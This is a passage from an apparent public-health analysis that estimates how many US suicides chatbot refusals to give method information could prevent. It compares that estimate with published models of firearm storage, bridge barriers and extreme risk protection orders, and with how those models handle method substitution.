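With the example's values, refusals would prevent at most 250 to 800 American suicides a year, or 0.5% to 1.6% of the total. The calculation assumes that everyone who looks up a method asks a chatbot first. If only a quarter do, the range falls to roughly 60 to 200.

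The upper limit may be too low, because investigators miss many searches and the inquests predate today's chatbots, which may have led more people to ask about methods. But adults seem to search less than the teenagers in the inquest study, which would lower the limit.

The same check limits N, the number of at-risk Americans who ask chatbots for method information each year. With the example's other values, N can be at most about 740,000. If it were higher, more people would die after looking up a method than even the 12.5% figure allows.

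A fall of about 1% in national suicides, roughly the size of the ceiling, would be very hard to detect. Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, found that articles were more likely to leave out the method after countries issued guidelines for journalists. They could combine only three studies of the effect on suicides. The pooled rate ratio was 0.97, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.11, so the data are consistent with anything from a 16% fall to an 11% rise.

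### How published models handle substitution

Researchers have published several estimates of how many lives restricting physical means could save. These estimates differ widely in how they account for substitution, which affects how comparable they are to an estimate for refusals.

*Association of Increased Safe Household Firearm Storage With Firearm Suicide* (2019), by a team led by Michael Monuteaux of Harvard Medical School, simulated what would happen if more American parents locked up their guns. The team started from youth firearm deaths in 2015, which numbered more than 1,100 according to Popular Science's *A third of youth firearm deaths could be prevented*. They took the protective effect of locked storage from an earlier study and ran the simulation with different assumptions about how many owners would start locking up their guns. They estimated that between 6% and 32% of the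 deaths were preventable.

The model counts firearm suicides and accidents, but not suicides by other methods. A teenager who couldn't reach a gun and died by suicide another way would count as a life saved. For suicides, this is the same as setting k × f0 to zero. It makes the estimate of suicides prevented too high unless nobody who switches method dies, but it doesn't affect the estimate of accidental deaths prevented.

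*Firearm Storage and Firearm Suicide* (Miller, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) gives some newer support for the protective effect. Among the 725 people studied, all of whom had died by suicide, those aged 15 to 20 were much less likely to have used a gun if every gun in the home was locked, but adults were not. Because the study included only people who had died, it shows a link between locked storage and the method used, but can't show how many lives locked storage saved.

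Economists also disagree about substitution. Ryen and Vimefall (2025), in *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions*, found four economic models of physical restrictions. One assumed that everyone would switch to another method, one that a few would, and one that nobody would. The fourth used a break-even test like the one for bare refusals. It calculated how many deaths a programme for pesticide sellers in Sri Lanka would have to prevent to be worth its cost, without estimating the programme's effect.

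*Cost-effectiveness of Installing Barriers at Bridge and Cliff Sites for Suicide Prevention* assumed no substitution, based on a pooled analysis that had found no effect on suicides at nearby locations. That is weak support for the assumption, because studies of this kind are too small to rule out a substantial rise in suicides at those locations.

The model with complete substitution is more cautious than it needs to be, but it still predicts a large benefit. In *Analysis of the cost effectiveness of a suicide barrier* (2013), Whitmer and Woods assumed that everyone stopped by a barrier on an American bridge would attempt suicide another way, and that 12% to 13% of the survivors would later die by suicide. About 30 people a year were dying at the bridge, and the model predicted that a barrier would prevent about 286 deaths over 20 years, nearly half of those expected. "Complete substitution"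 here means that every attempt still happens, although fewer people die. In the formula, k is 100% but f0 is well below f1.

Allowing for later suicides makes little difference to the estimate for refusals. If 12% to 13% of the 108 people saved in the worked example later died by suicide, refusals would still have prevented about 95 suicides.

The closest published match to the formula concerns court orders that let the police remove guns from people in danger. Miller, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Updated Estimate of the Number of Extreme Risk Protection Orders*, used records of 762 people in Connecticut who had received these orders, 21 of whom died by suicide. Using typical case fatality rates, they estimated that the 21 deaths came from about 187 suicidal acts. They assumed that without the orders, the same 187 acts would have happened with the mix of methods that gun owners normally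 use. That would have led to about 55 deaths, so the orders prevented an estimated 34, or one for every 22 orders.

An earlier estimate from the same records was one for every ten, and the difference came mainly from one input. The earlier researchers had guessed that 70% of the acts would have involved a gun if the police had not intervened, while Miller and colleagues used data on Californian gun owners to put the figure at 28%. If one guess can more than double an estimate based on known people and recorded deaths, an estimate for anonymous chatbot users should have much wider error bars.

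In the worked example, preventing one death takes about 830 refusals, 37 times the number of court orders needed to prevent one. Part of the gap arises because people under court orders made about five times as many suicidal acts per person, though their records cover several years rather than one. Removing the guns also lowered the risk of death by 18 percentage points for each suicidal act expected without the intervention, compared with 12 in the example. The remaining factor of five comes from the assumption that 80% of refused users find the information elsewhere. The court-order model doesn't need this assumption, because anyone who obtained another gun and died is already counted among the 21 deaths.

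Raifman, Sampson and Galea (2020), in *Suicide fatalities in the US compared to Canada*, calculated that the United States would have 11,630 fewer suicides a year if it had Canada's suicide rates. Other methods would replace 36% of the firearm suicides avoided, close to the 40% in the worked example. But the two countries differ in more than gun ownership, so the 36% doesn't measure substitution alone. *Forecasting the impact of means restriction on the suicide mortality rate*, which covers the Americas, projects different effects for men and women, with about 15,400 fewer male suicides in the final year of its forecast but no reduction among women in the first three years.

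Barber and Miller estimate that advising families to keep guns away from a suicidal relative would save 3,600 to 3,900 lives a year if the advice reached every American household with both a gun and a suicidal person, and a quarter of them acted on it. Chatbots could give this advice, though in the studies reviewed earlier none did so without being asked. If the benefit is proportional to the number of households that act, persuading 2% of all households with a gun and a suicidal person would save about 300 lives a year, which is more than the lower ceiling of 250 for refusals in the worked example.
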